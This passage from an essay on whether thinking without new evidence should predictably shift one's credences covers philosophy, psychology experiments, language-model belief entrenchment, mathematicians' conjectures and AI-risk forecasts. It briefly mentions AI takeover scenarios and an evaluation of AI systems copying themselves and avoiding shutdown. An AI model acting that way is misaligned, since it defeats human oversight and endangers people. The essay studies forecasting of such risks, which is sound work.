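Trust rules this out for the sequence as a whole, so Dorst has Haley forget each set of letters before she sees the next. She keeps her resulting credence but can no longer check whether the letters justified it. Each search then improves her expected accuracy about the coins, but the whole series leaves her confident of a claim she initially thought was as likely to be false as true. Dorst calls this a tragedy, and accepts that someone choosing a policy for her whole life would do better to scrutinise both sides equally. The researcher is planning a whole week, so she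 can choose such a policy, and her notes make it easier to return to earlier reasons.

Dorst also simulated people who repeatedly chose which of two conflicting studies to check for flaws. They always checked the study that they expected would improve their accuracy most. One group was better at finding flaws in studies against a claim, and the other in studies for it. Both groups started out 50% confident in the claim, and they ended at averages of about 60% and 39% respectively. In a related simulation, people who never missed a flaw stayed at about 50%, so the drift depends on searches that can miss flaws.

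### Do real people drift?

Dorst tested this on 250 English speakers and excluded 25 of them for failing attention checks. Each participant gave credences about four coin tosses. He randomly assigned some participants to word puzzles and others to draws from an urn. He also varied whether a solvable puzzle meant heads or tails.

The urns tested whether people simply underreact to weak evidence. For half of the urn group, heads meant the urn held one black marble and one of another colour, and tails meant it held no black marbles. Drawing a black marble proved heads, while drawing any other colour was weak but easily interpreted evidence of tails. For the other half, heads and tails were reversed.

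| Average final credence in heads | Solvable puzzle or black marble means heads | Solvable puzzle or black marble means tails | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21.4 points |
| Urn draws | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6.5 points |

The word puzzles pushed people's confidence apart significantly more than the urns did, as Dorst had predicted. But the experiment supports his explanation much less strongly. In his model, people who miss a word should end up more confident that there is one than people whose puzzle has no solution (67% against 33%). Among participants who said they had found nothing, the averages were 42% and 39%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Dorst suspects that their reports of finding a word were unreliable. When he instead treated only people who were 100% confident as having found a word, the averages for the rest were 52% and 45%. That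 difference was significant, but he had not planned the analysis in advance.

A simpler explanation is that people overestimate how often they miss words. Suppose someone finds half of the words that exist but thinks she finds only a fifth. When she finds no word, she will lower her credence to 0.44 instead of 0.33, and her average credence will be 0.58, as in Dorst's model. She would not foresee this drift, because her expected shift is zero by her own estimate of her ability. The urn group did not have this problem, because the description of the urns gave them the odds. Dorst acknowledges that the experiment shows only that he could predict the participants' drift, not that they could have predicted it themselves.

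### Fishing for compliments

Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, argues that nobody can knowingly set up an inquiry that they expect to favour one answer. He imagines wanting evidence that his colleagues like him, whether or not they do. Asking a well-informed friend to speak up only if they like him would be pointless, because he could infer from the friend's silence that they don't.

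Some theories of evidence imply that a cleverer plan would work. On these theories, a person who looks at a red wall in good light gets conclusive evidence that it is red, but one who looks at a white wall under a red light learns only that it looks red. Salow could then ask his friend to paint a white wall red if he is popular, and to shine a red light on it if he isn't. If he starts at 50%, he will either become certain that he is popular or stay at 50%, so his expected later credence is 75%. Salow thinks it absurd that anyone could reassure himself this way, so he concludes that these theories are wrong.

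He replaces them with the access principle, which holds that a person's evidence always settles what that evidence includes and what it doesn't. Under some standard assumptions, he shows that biased inquiry is possible only if this principle fails, and that any such failure could be used to bias an inquiry. He admits that the principle is a radical conclusion and that some readers may prefer to accept biased inquiry.

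In another of Salow's cases, the friend presents a red wall and a real bird call if Salow is popular. Otherwise, the friend tosses a coin and fakes either the wall or the call. According to the theories that Salow rejects, he will become certain that he is popular if he is. If he isn't, his evidence will rule out one of the two ways of being unpopular, and his credence that he is popular will rise from 50% to 2/3. So he is sure to become more confident whatever the truth is. This violates Trust, because someone at 50% can have at most a 75% chance of rationally reaching 2/3. The plan that uses only the wall does not violate Trust.

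Haley's puzzles could be used the same way. The friend could give Salow a solvable puzzle if he is popular and an unsolvable one if he isn't. In Dorst's model, Salow should expect his credence that he is popular to rise to 58%. Salow would say that failing to find a word is evidence that he is unpopular, and that anyone who thinks the plan through will treat it that way. This is convincing for the wall, where there is little to think through, but less so for the puzzle, because a person may have a faint sense that a word is there without knowing how strongly that sense supports there being one.

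Salow's proof assumes that the reasoner is logically omniscient and will not discover new possibilities, so it does not cover a week of pure reflection. He leaves open whether someone could bias an inquiry carried out entirely in her head, though he suspects this would be harder than it seems.

### Planning for your own mistakes

A person may be unable to follow the rule for revising beliefs that would serve her best. In *Updating Without Evidence*, Isaacs and Russell (2022) therefore judge a rule by how accurate people's beliefs become when they try to follow it, taking their mistakes into account.

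In one example, a woman is waiting in a café for an old friend. The next person through the door is equally likely to be the friend or a stranger who looks similar. She always recognises the friend, but she mistakes the stranger for the friend half the time and can't tell when she has. She plans to become certain that it is her friend if it is, and to stay 50% confident if it is the stranger. When she mistakes the stranger for her friend, she becomes certain of something false.

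| Plan | Average later credence that it is the friend | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 0.5 whoever comes in | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Be certain if it is the friend, otherwise stay at 0.5, and make no mistakes | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Try to follow that plan, but make the usual mistakes | 0.875 | 0.31 |
| Aim for 2/3 if it is the friend and 0 if it is a stranger, and make the usual mistakes | 0.50 | 0.17 |

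Trying to follow the plan is worse than not looking at all, even though the plan sounds sensible. Isaacs and Russell show that the last plan in the table is best. Three-quarters of the time, she will respond as if she sees the friend. She will be right on two-thirds of those occasions, so her best credence then is 2/3.

With this plan her expected shift is zero, and the same holds in every case that Isaacs and Russell model this way. For each way the person might read the situation, the best credence to plan for is the chance that the claim is true given that reading. Those chances, weighted by how often each reading occurs, average to the person's starting credence.

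This is a problem for Dorst. If Haley reliably ended at 2/3 when she had missed a word and at 1/3 when there was no word to find, she would do better to plan to end at 1 and 0 instead. If she sometimes confused the two situations, her best plan would have an expected shift of zero. Dorst has to assume that these better plans aren't available to her, perhaps because she can't adjust her responses that finely.

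Isaacs and Russell give another case where limits like this can matter. Someone is so anxious about a brother's application to music school that they can sustain only credences of 0, 0.5 and 1. The brother has a 90% chance of admission if he wins a competition and a 10% chance if he loses. Moving to 1 after a win and to 0 after a loss minimizes the person's expected squared error.

In the original case the brother is 50% likely to win, so the expected shift is zero. If he is instead 60% likely to win, the anxious sibling's best available credence beforehand is still 50%, but their average credence afterwards will be 60%. They can therefore foresee a rise of ten percentage points. People who round their p(doom) to 5%, 10% or 20% have a milder version of this problem, but unlike the sibling, they can solve it by not rounding.

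### Credences in the middle of reasoning

A credence that someone holds partway through her reasoning may be a different kind of estimate from her conclusion. In *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, Staffel calls attitudes formed during reasoning transitional and those reached as conclusions terminal. She argues that a credence can be either, but that a belief is appropriate only as a conclusion.

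Staffel thinks conclusions and the credences people hold before reaching them must meet different standards. In *Pro tem rationality*, she argues that the usual ideas of justification suit conclusions, and that philosophers have no adequate theory of what makes a credence rational while someone is still reasoning. In her book *Unfinished business*, Staffel (2025) calls the standard for unfinished reasoning pro tem ("for the time being") and the standard for conclusions pro toto.

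Under this distinction, some foreseeable shifts are harmless. Suppose the researcher goes through all her reasons for worry by Wednesday and leaves her reasons for optimism until Thursday. On Wednesday evening her estimate might be 25%, and she might expect it to fall. That figure can correctly reflect the reasons she has considered so far, and it is reasonable for her to expect it to change when she adds the rest.

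But a shopper who has to say what the bill will be before she finishes adding should estimate the final total, not give the running total. Likewise, if somebody asks the researcher for her p(doom) on Wednesday, or she has to make a decision that depends on it, she should give or use her best forecast of where she will end up, corrected for any bias she expects. The van Fraassen argument applies to that forecast, because it is the number she would bet on. Staffel's distinction therefore allows a working figure that drifts predictably, but it does not justify publishing that figure as a considered estimate.

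### Possibilities that had not occurred to her

Thinking can also turn up a possibility that a person had never considered and so had given no credence. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013) propose in *Reverse Bayesianism* that when this happens, the old possibilities should keep their likelihoods relative to one another.

Suppose that on Monday the researcher can think of only one kind of AI catastrophe, a sudden takeover. She gives it 10% and gives 90% to no catastrophe. On Wednesday it occurs to her that people might gradually hand over control until they could no longer take it back. If she gives this new possibility 10% and follows the rule, she shrinks the old ones in proportion, to 9% and 81%, and her p(doom) rises to 19%. The rule preserves the nine-to-one ratio between the old possibilities, but it doesn't set the probability of the new one, which determines how far her p(doom)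 moves.

Karni and Vierø distinguish discovering new outcomes and actions from discovering new links between them, which can make possible something a person had ruled out. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later generalised the theory so that a discovery can also rule out something the person had thought possible.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson criticised the rule in 2021 because a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. For example, a reader of a detective story might think the butler three times as likely as the gardener to be the murderer, because only the butler had a key. If it then occurs to her that someone could have copied the key, she has less reason to favour the butler. A defender of the rule could treat "the gardener, with a copied key" as a new possibility and keep the ratios among the others. But the rule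 would then provide very little guidance on how the gardener's overall chances should change.

On either view, the researcher did nothing wrong on Monday if she had no reason to expect a discovery, but she may have had a reason. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to people who assign a probability to discovering things they can't yet imagine. Suppose that in about half of her earlier weeks the researcher thought of a new kind of catastrophe, and that each time this raised her p(doom) from about 10% to 19%. She should then start this week at 14.5%, go to 19% if she thinks of something new, and fall back to 10% if she doesn't.

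She should also count the weeks in which she thought of new ways for things to go well, since these would reduce or even reverse the correction. Without such a record, she may still suspect that she has overlooked something, but she has little basis for guessing which way it would move her estimate.

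## What happens when people and language models think longer without new facts?

Someone who has no record of how extra thinking has changed her own beliefs can look at how it has changed other people's. In many experiments, people who thought longer moved further in the direction they already leaned, or toward whatever possibility the experimenter had asked them to think about. Language models show a similar pattern, although measurements of their beliefs are harder to interpret.

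### Attitudes that grow stronger with thought

The social psychologist Abraham Tesser studied what became known as the mere-thought effect in the 1970s. In an experiment he published with Sadler in 1973, each participant had a partner who came across as either likeable or dislikeable. Some participants then had time to think about the partner, while others did a distracting task. Those who had time to think ended up liking a likeable partner more, and a dislikeable one less, than the distracted participants did, even though they had learned nothing further about him.

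Psychologists have demonstrated the effect repeatedly since then, according to *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect* (Tormala, Leone and Clarkson, 2011). The traditional explanation is that people with more time come up with more thoughts that agree with their attitude, and these make the attitude more extreme. The paper reports three experiments on a second explanation, that more time also makes people more confident in their thoughts. The researcher with the notes could detect the first process by listing her new thoughts and checking how much they overlap, but the second might not show up in such a list.

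The effect of thinking also seems to depend on how much people know at the start. In one experiment, thinking made attitudes significantly more extreme than distraction did when participants started with four pieces of information, but not with eight. In *Message-induced polarization and depolarization*, Min (2005) found that mere thought made attitudes to alcohol and food slightly more extreme, while analysing the reasons for them made them slightly more moderate.

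Analysing reasons may not reliably make people's views less extreme, since a better-known finding of a similar kind has failed to replicate. Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman reported in 2013 that people became less extreme about complex policies after trying to explain in detail how the policies would work. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes three preregistered attempts to repeat this, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. None of the key effects was statistically significant.

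All of these experiments measured attitudes, which have no correct value to compare them with. In an online study by Lord and Rebollar (2022), some participants attributed personality traits to supporters and opponents of legal abortion, while others only listed synonyms for traits. Afterward, the first group felt warmer toward the people they agreed with and colder toward those they disagreed with. Wishes may also play a part. Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change* that people's attitudes move toward the ones they would like to have. If credences behave like attitudes, thinking alone should make worried people more worried about AI and unworried people less worried, which gives no reason to expect everybody's p(doom) to rise.

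### Explaining one outcome

Other experiments did measure probabilities. Typically, some participants explain how an outcome could happen, or just imagine it, and then everyone estimates how likely it is. The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed this work in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true.

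Koehler proposes that people do the task by temporarily assuming the hypothesis is true and asking how well it would account for what they know. While doing this, they see the problem in the hypothesis's terms, interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour, and search for information that bears on it, so they give less thought to other possibilities. On this account, any task that makes someone treat a claim as true for a while will raise their confidence in it.

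The researcher's p(doom) would then rise after a week spent writing out how an AI catastrophe could happen, and fall after a week spent writing out how things could go well. Some change would be reasonable, because she may find a story easier or harder to tell than she expected. But when a story proves hard to tell, her credence in that outcome should fall, and these falls should balance the rises on average. When an experimenter can raise people's confidence just by choosing what they explain, the falls must be too small or too rare. Similarly, Dorst could choose which way people's beliefs drifted in his word puzzles by choosing what a solvable puzzle meant.

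Having to justify a judgment doesn't always make people more confident in it. In one experiment, people who had to justify their judgments of whether two stories were analogous rated the match as sounder than a control group did, and were worse at telling deep similarities from superficial ones. In another experiment, which used a different kind of judgment task, people who had to justify their judgments were less confident but equally accurate.

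The usual correction is to consider the opposite. Earlier research had found that people were wrong about 20% of the time when they said they were certain of an answer, and that they would bet money on these answers. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people mostly look for reasons that support the answer they have chosen. In their first experiment, participants listed reasons for and against both answers before choosing, and their confidence matched their accuracy much better. In the second, participants chose first and then wrote down a reason. Writing a reason for their choice made no difference, but writing a reason against it improved the match.

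The researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that no catastrophe will happen, so for her, considering the opposite means working out how one might. Considering the opposite would probably raise her p(doom) and lower that of someone who starts at 90%. The technique can also be overdone. When psychologists asked people for several competing explanations, the explanations improved and people became more willing to look for further information, but those who had several good explanations could feel they needed no more data.

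### Splitting a claim into cases

People also change a probability when they break a claim into parts. Amos Tversky and Koehler explained this in *Support Theory* (1994), which treats a judged probability as a comparison between two descriptions. Let s(A) be the support for a description A, meaning roughly how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

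s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory's main assumption is that a description gains support when its cases are listed, even if the list adds nothing to its meaning. Tversky and Koehler call listing the cases "unpacking". In one of their experiments, one group put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Another group gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. More than nine in ten American deaths are from natural causes, so the unpacked total was closer to the truth. But the theory predicts that unpacking "unnatural causes" will also raise that estimate, which was already too high.

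Suppose the researcher's support for "catastrophe" is 1 and her support for "no catastrophe" is 9, so her p(doom) is 10%. During the week she unpacks "catastrophe" into a sudden takeover, a gradual loss of control and an engineered pandemic, and its support grows to 1.8. Her p(doom) rises to 1.8/10.8, or about 17%. If she then unpacks "no catastrophe" into the ways things could go well, and its support also grows by 80%, her p(doom) returns to 10%. She can predict the direction of her shift if she knows which side she will unpack.

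This differs from thinking of a kind of catastrophe that had never occurred to her. If someone had asked her on Monday whether "catastrophe" included an engineered pandemic, she would have said yes. Her 10% was already supposed to cover it, so either she left it out of her first estimate or she gave it too much weight in her second. Support theory describes the change but doesn't establish which estimate is better.

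Expertise does not seem to remove the effect. In a 2012 experiment, 32 men who had experience planning searches for missing people estimated the chance that a fictional lost person had left the search area. Those who first unpacked this possibility into five ways it could have happened gave higher estimates than those who unpacked the possibility that the person was still in the area. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) calls the effect robust, and reports that unpacking a journey raised people's estimates of its carbon dioxide emissions but had no direct effect on whether they would switch from flying to the train.

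Koehler, Brenner and Tversky report in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* that when people judge several competing possibilities one at a time, their probabilities add up to a higher total if the evidence fits many of the possibilities well. A person reading detailed notes that seem to fit every scenario may therefore overestimate the probability of each one.

However, some researchers found that splitting a category into unrepresentative examples lowered its judged probability, which support theory does not allow. So the researcher can expect her estimate to rise if she lists the most typical ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, but listing far-fetched ones could lower it. The theory also implies that when there are only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them will add up to 1, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*,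 found totals above 1 in some of their experiments and below 1 in others.

### Which way language models move

The test by He and colleagues described earlier can show whether language models have a similar tendency. The line they fitted was:

change in belief = β₁ × starting belief + β₀ + error

They call the slope β₁ the Martingale Score, and they call a positive slope belief entrenchment.

With a positive slope, beliefs can move in opposite directions depending on where they start. Suppose β₁ is 0.1 and β₀ is −0.05. On average, a belief of 0.8 then rises by 0.03, a belief of 0.2 falls by 0.03, and a belief of 0.5 stays the same. A p(doom) of 10% would fall to 6%. If every belief instead rises by 0.05, the slope is zero, so the reasoner gets a perfect Martingale Score even though its changes are predictable. A drift in one direction, like the researcher's 5 points, would show up in β₀,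 which the score leaves out.

He and colleagues used three kinds of questions. The first were forecasting questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, about events that happened after the models' training data ended. The second came from r/ChangeMyView, an internet forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. For the third, the model read the abstract and reviews of a paper submitted to a machine learning conference and decided whether to accept the paper. The table below shows results for models that reasoned step by step with no special instructions.

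| Model | Forecasting | r/ChangeMyView | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

All of these slopes except GPT-4o's on forecasting are significantly different from zero. Each slope describes a single step of reasoning, so even small ones can add up over several steps. For example, if the slope is 0.1 and beliefs move away from 0.5, a belief's distance from 0.5 grows by a tenth at each step, and a belief of 0.60 becomes 0.66 after five steps.

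He and colleagues also tried instructing the model either to argue only for its existing view or to keep in mind that it might be wrong. The average scores were 0.082 with the first instruction, 0.072 with the second and 0.075 with neither, so reminding the model that it might be wrong made hardly any difference. Of the 54 step-by-step setups, 51 had a positive slope. The three negative slopes all came from paper review under the instruction to argue only for the existing view, where one would have expected the steepest positive slopes, which raises some doubt about what the score measures.

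Making a model argue with a copy of itself worked better for forecasting. None of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero, and 12 were slightly negative. This fits what Koriat and colleagues found, that people benefit from having to produce a contrary reason. In paper review, though, the debates had slopes as high as 0.25.

### Does entrenchment make forecasts worse?

For the forecasting questions, He and colleagues could compare the models' beliefs with what happened. They used the Brier score, the average squared error, which is 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. With step-by-step reasoning, setups with a slope near zero scored slightly better than 0.25, while those with a slope of 0.04 scored worse. The link remained after they controlled for the model, the instruction and the type of reasoning. They describe it as causal, but the setups may have differed in other ways too,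 and they acknowledge that they did not find the link in paper review.

On average, the models' beliefs moved slightly toward the truth as they reasoned. A reasoner can get closer to the truth on average and still end up with beliefs that are too extreme, for example by raising a probability from 0.6 to 0.8 when it should have stopped at 0.7.

The slope also depends on how well calibrated the starting beliefs were. Suppose a model starts out underconfident, so that 90% of the claims it puts at 0.8 are true and only 10% of those it puts at 0.2 are. Good reasoning would move these beliefs to 0.9 and 0.1 on average, which gives a slope of about 0.33. An observer who assumed the starting beliefs were well calibrated would call this entrenchment. Initial underconfidence probably doesn't explain most of the forecasting results, since steeper slopes went with worse forecasts, but it could explain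 some of the slope on r/ChangeMyView, where there are no right answers to check against.

A bigger weakness is that the beliefs came from the separate judge model, GPT-4o, rather than from the models doing the reasoning. GPT-4o filled in a probability after every step, and was instructed to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer". The first number is therefore GPT-4o's estimate before taking the reasoning into account, and the later ones show how far the reasoning changed that estimate. A one-sided chain of reasoning could produce a steep slope whatever probabilities the model that wrote it would have given. The judge also received the whole chain at once, so later steps could have influenced its earlier numbers.

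He and colleagues checked the judge against two people, who rated 20 and 18 problems. Their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. This suggests that human readers form similar impressions but doesn't show what the reasoning model would have bet.

Some of the setups also involve more than reflection. In a debate, each copy reads arguments it did not write. In paper review, the prompt includes the reviewers' criticisms, and much of the reasoning may be spent absorbing them. Step-by-step reasoning about a forecast is closest to the researcher's week, and it had the smallest slopes, averaging 0.037 compared with 0.103 on r/ChangeMyView.

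### Longer reasoning in newer work

The six models date from 2024 and 2025. The leading models are now trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and He and colleagues did not systematically study models of this kind. DeepSeek R1, the only such model in the table, was significantly less entrenched than the rest, and its changes of belief were more likely to be toward the truth.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes work by Lacombe and colleagues in which language models became more overconfident when given larger budgets for reasoning. The models' accuracy fell sharply while their confidence stayed high.

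*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers a mathematical model of how this could happen. The language model picks an answer at the start and then writes reasoning that depends on it. Its confidence reflects the share of the reasoning that agrees with the answer, so confidence is supposed to grow with length, while the chance of being right is fixed at the first step. The argument has a gap, because text that is 80% favourable throughout is no more favourable after a thousand words than after a hundred. For confidence to keep rising, each favourable passage must make the next passage more likely to be favourable too. The mathematical model also assumes that reasoning never corrects the first answer, which isn't true of language models that solve hard mathematical problems by working on them longer.

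Longer reasoning may not by itself raise confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that they were more confident on average when they reasoned first than when they answered immediately. But among answers given after reasoning, longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence. The two results are compatible because hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more doubt. Measuring the effect of extra thinking therefore requires giving a model the same question with different amounts of reasoning. *The Cost of Reasoning* suggests that confidence may rise because the answer already appears in the model's reasoning by the time the model commits to it. This resembles Koehler's account of people who assume a hypothesis is true in order to explain it.

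The wording of a model's reasoning can also affect its confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) searched models' reasoning for short phrases associated with overconfidence. Preventing the models from producing those phrases brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. If removing a stock phrase undoes a rise in confidence, the rise probably didn't come from working out what the evidence implied.

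### What mathematicians believe before there is a proof

Mathematics shows the effects of thinking most clearly, because the answer to an open problem already follows from what mathematicians accept. The computer scientist Ron Fagin gave an extreme example in William Gasarch's *The P=?NP Poll* (2002). P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Fagin spent a few days a year on it. He said he had proved at least twice that NP and the related class co-NP are different, which would settle the question, and at least twice that they are the same. His longest-lived proof lasted about three days and fooled some very smart people. Fagin's credence in either answer must have swung widely while he worked on these proofs, but he had no reason to expect it to end up higher or lower than it began.

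Gasarch repeated the poll twice, and compared all three in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*.

| Poll | People who answered | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Everyone else | Share for P ≠ NP among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 30 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 14 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 0 | 88% |

The last column hardly changes, so most of the rise from 61% to 83% and then 88% came from people who would once have given no opinion, or some answer other than yes or no. In 2019 Gasarch used an online form that offered only yes and no, and he suspects that people felt obliged to tick one. The blog post *Guess Which Way?* (2024) instead takes the rise as growing confidence that P and NP are different.

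The percentages are also shares of respondents, not credences. If 88% of researchers say that P ≠ NP, each of them could be 60% sure or 99% sure. Different people answered each time, and they had seen new results and heard their colleagues' opinions in between. Among those who Gasarch judged had thought seriously about the problem, 99% chose P ≠ NP in 2019, compared with 87% of the others. This could be because thinking about the problem makes people more confident, or because confident people are more likely to work on it.

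Another of Gasarch's questions separates what people believe from what they expect somebody to prove. He asked those who believed P ≠ NP to imagine that three eminent researchers had told them the problem was solved, but not which way. Of the 89 who answered, 17 switched to P = NP. They thought P ≠ NP was true but so hard to prove that a solution was more likely to be a proof of P = NP.

A lack of progress can also change minds. In 2012, all 13 people who answered thought that P = BPP, which means roughly that random choices don't let fast programs solve any more problems. By 2019, 33 of 94 disagreed. Gasarch thought this might be because the respondents were less expert, but he also wondered whether people had lost faith because results of this kind had slowed down. His example was L = RL, a similar claim about programs with very little memory, which seemed harder to prove than it had ten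 years earlier. "Maybe it's not true!" he wrote. In October 2026, OpenAI showed that L = RL is true by proving a stronger statement.

### Conjectures that AI has settled

AI systems settled several other famous conjectures in 2026, so we can now check some of what mathematicians believed about them. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than n. According to OpenAI's announcement, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, people widely believed for decades that a square grid was essentially the best arrangement. In May 2026 OpenAI's model disproved both the conjecture and this belief by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

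Opinion was divided on the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems no fast program can beat certain known approximations unless P = NP. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Subhash Khot's prizewinning research* that there was "no firm consensus around it", and Windows on Theory's *Truth vs Proof* (2012) described what the world would look like if it were false. OpenAI proved the conjecture in October 2026. In July, a counterexample found with AI refuted the Jacobian conjecture in algebra for three or more dimensions, but no comparable record of opinion on that conjecture seems to exist.

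A few cases cannot show whether mathematicians' credences are well calibrated, especially since nobody asked them for numbers. The sample may also be skewed. A single counterexample can refute a conjecture, while a proof has to cover every case, so false conjectures may be settled sooner than true ones. *Guess Which Way?* mentions the four-colour theorem among older problems that turned out as most people had guessed.

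Forecasters estimated when the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the prime numbers are distributed, would be settled, but gave no probability that it was true. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the AI model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus had been 2035, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, and a month before that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

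Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the Metaculus estimate was in the 2040s as recently as July. It then moved a long way in a few months, but AI systems were solving one well-known problem after another during that time, so we can learn little from the change about the effect of reflection alone. Mowshowitz also describes a case where more thought might have helped. Someone asked Claude how likely a proof was within a 40-day window, and it answered 0.05% and called anything over 0.5% badly miscalibrated. When Claude reviewed its mistakes afterwards, it decided that the biggest was not considering why anyone would ask.

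In the week after the announcement, a prediction market's probability that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Traders who believed the 5% figure should have given at most a 10% chance to a rise that large. Mowshowitz thinks that traders overreacted, but also that the probability should already have been above 5%. If he is right, traders could have made part of the rise earlier by thinking harder about the AI results they had already seen.

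## How have AI risk and timeline estimates moved when only the reasoning changed?

Forecasters have substantially revised their estimates of AI risk and timelines after rethinking them, but almost never after reasoning alone. They also read the news, hear criticism and try new AI systems while they think, and afterwards they often can't say what changed their minds. In a few cases, they left enough of a record to roughly separate the causes.

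### Carlsmith's 5%

In his 2021 report on AI risk, Carlsmith gave a 5% probability to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. He reached it by multiplying several probabilities, starting with a 65% chance that people would develop the relevant systems by then, meaning AI that is highly capable and pursues goals. His argument needs such systems, so the probability of catastrophe if they exist was

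5% / 65% = 7.7%

The report therefore implied that someone living alongside such systems should be about 92% confident of being safe. Carlsmith imagined facing machines, possibly billions of them, that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion. He expected that he would be much more than 8% scared, and decided that his original 5% estimate was too low. In a note added to the report in May 2022, he raised it to above 10%. If he still thought there was a 65% chance that the systems would exist, his new estimate implies a risk of more than 15% if they do.

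He had both numbers in 2021, so he could have made this comparison then, and predicted his own fear, without any new evidence. But the comparison may not explain the whole rise. By the limit on large increases, he should have thought it less than 50% likely that his estimate would ever double. He says that maybe he had since received enough worrying evidence to justify such a change, or maybe he had simply been wrong. Asking the question in a second way can also raise the answer by itself, as unpacking a claim does, so the higher estimate isn't necessarily the better one.

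Most of *Predictable updating about AI risk* concerns foreseeable new evidence and gut reactions to it. For example, in April 2023 Carlsmith opened a paper in which 25 artificial characters lived in a simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. He felt himself take the idea that we live in a simulation more seriously. A friend had told him months earlier that such things were coming, and he hadn't doubted it. So an observation set off the change, even though he learned almost nothing from it that he hadn't expected.

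Carlsmith generally trusts his later, more frightened self, because that self will have seen more of what happened and because people close to an event often grasp what they previously knew only in the abstract. He writes that a journalist may have the right casualty count, but that he trusts the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty means. He makes an exception for known biases. Someone with a flying phobia may know that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't adopt that estimate beforehand. Likewise, if he expected to be calmer when he saw advanced AI, he would take that as a reason to worry less now.

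Carlsmith's first reason doesn't apply to a week of pure reflection. The second might, if the researcher spends the week imagining the situation more vividly. But vivid imagining can also mislead, as it does when people with a flying phobia picture crashes. They can check their fear against accident statistics, but nobody has such statistics for superintelligence.

Carlsmith also reports that his worry varies from day to day. Sometimes he can't see how things could go well, and at other times the argument for doom seems to require too many specific events. Katja Grace suggested to him that a person may be able to keep only some of the evidence in mind at once. If so, the average of many days' estimates is probably better than the latest one, and a single change from Monday to Sunday is weak evidence of where further thought would lead.

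### Two months of argument

Even long discussion with opponents may barely change people's estimates. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group consisted of experts on AI risk, and the sceptical group was mostly superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. The project followed up on a 2022 tournament that had revealed large disagreements between the two kinds of forecaster.

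At the end, the concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The definition covered human extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Neither group had moved substantially toward the other.

Much of what could have changed the participants' forecasts was new information. They read background material and each other's arguments, and discussed their disagreements online and in video calls. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only weeks earlier, and participants could follow the news throughout. Only the time they spent reworking their own forecasts resembles the researcher's week. The study therefore can't isolate the effect of reflection, but if reflection had a large effect on either group, something else must have cancelled it.

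The Institute found little sign that participants had failed to engage. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that the answer to one of the top questions would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points between the groups by only about one point on average.

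The groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The median probability that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how quickly the world can change, and people's views on that depend on many other beliefs formed over a lifetime. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) presents the project as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration. At least one group was badly wrong about the risk by 2100, even if its estimate was stable, and two months of work didn't show which one.

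### Five years from rebuilding a model

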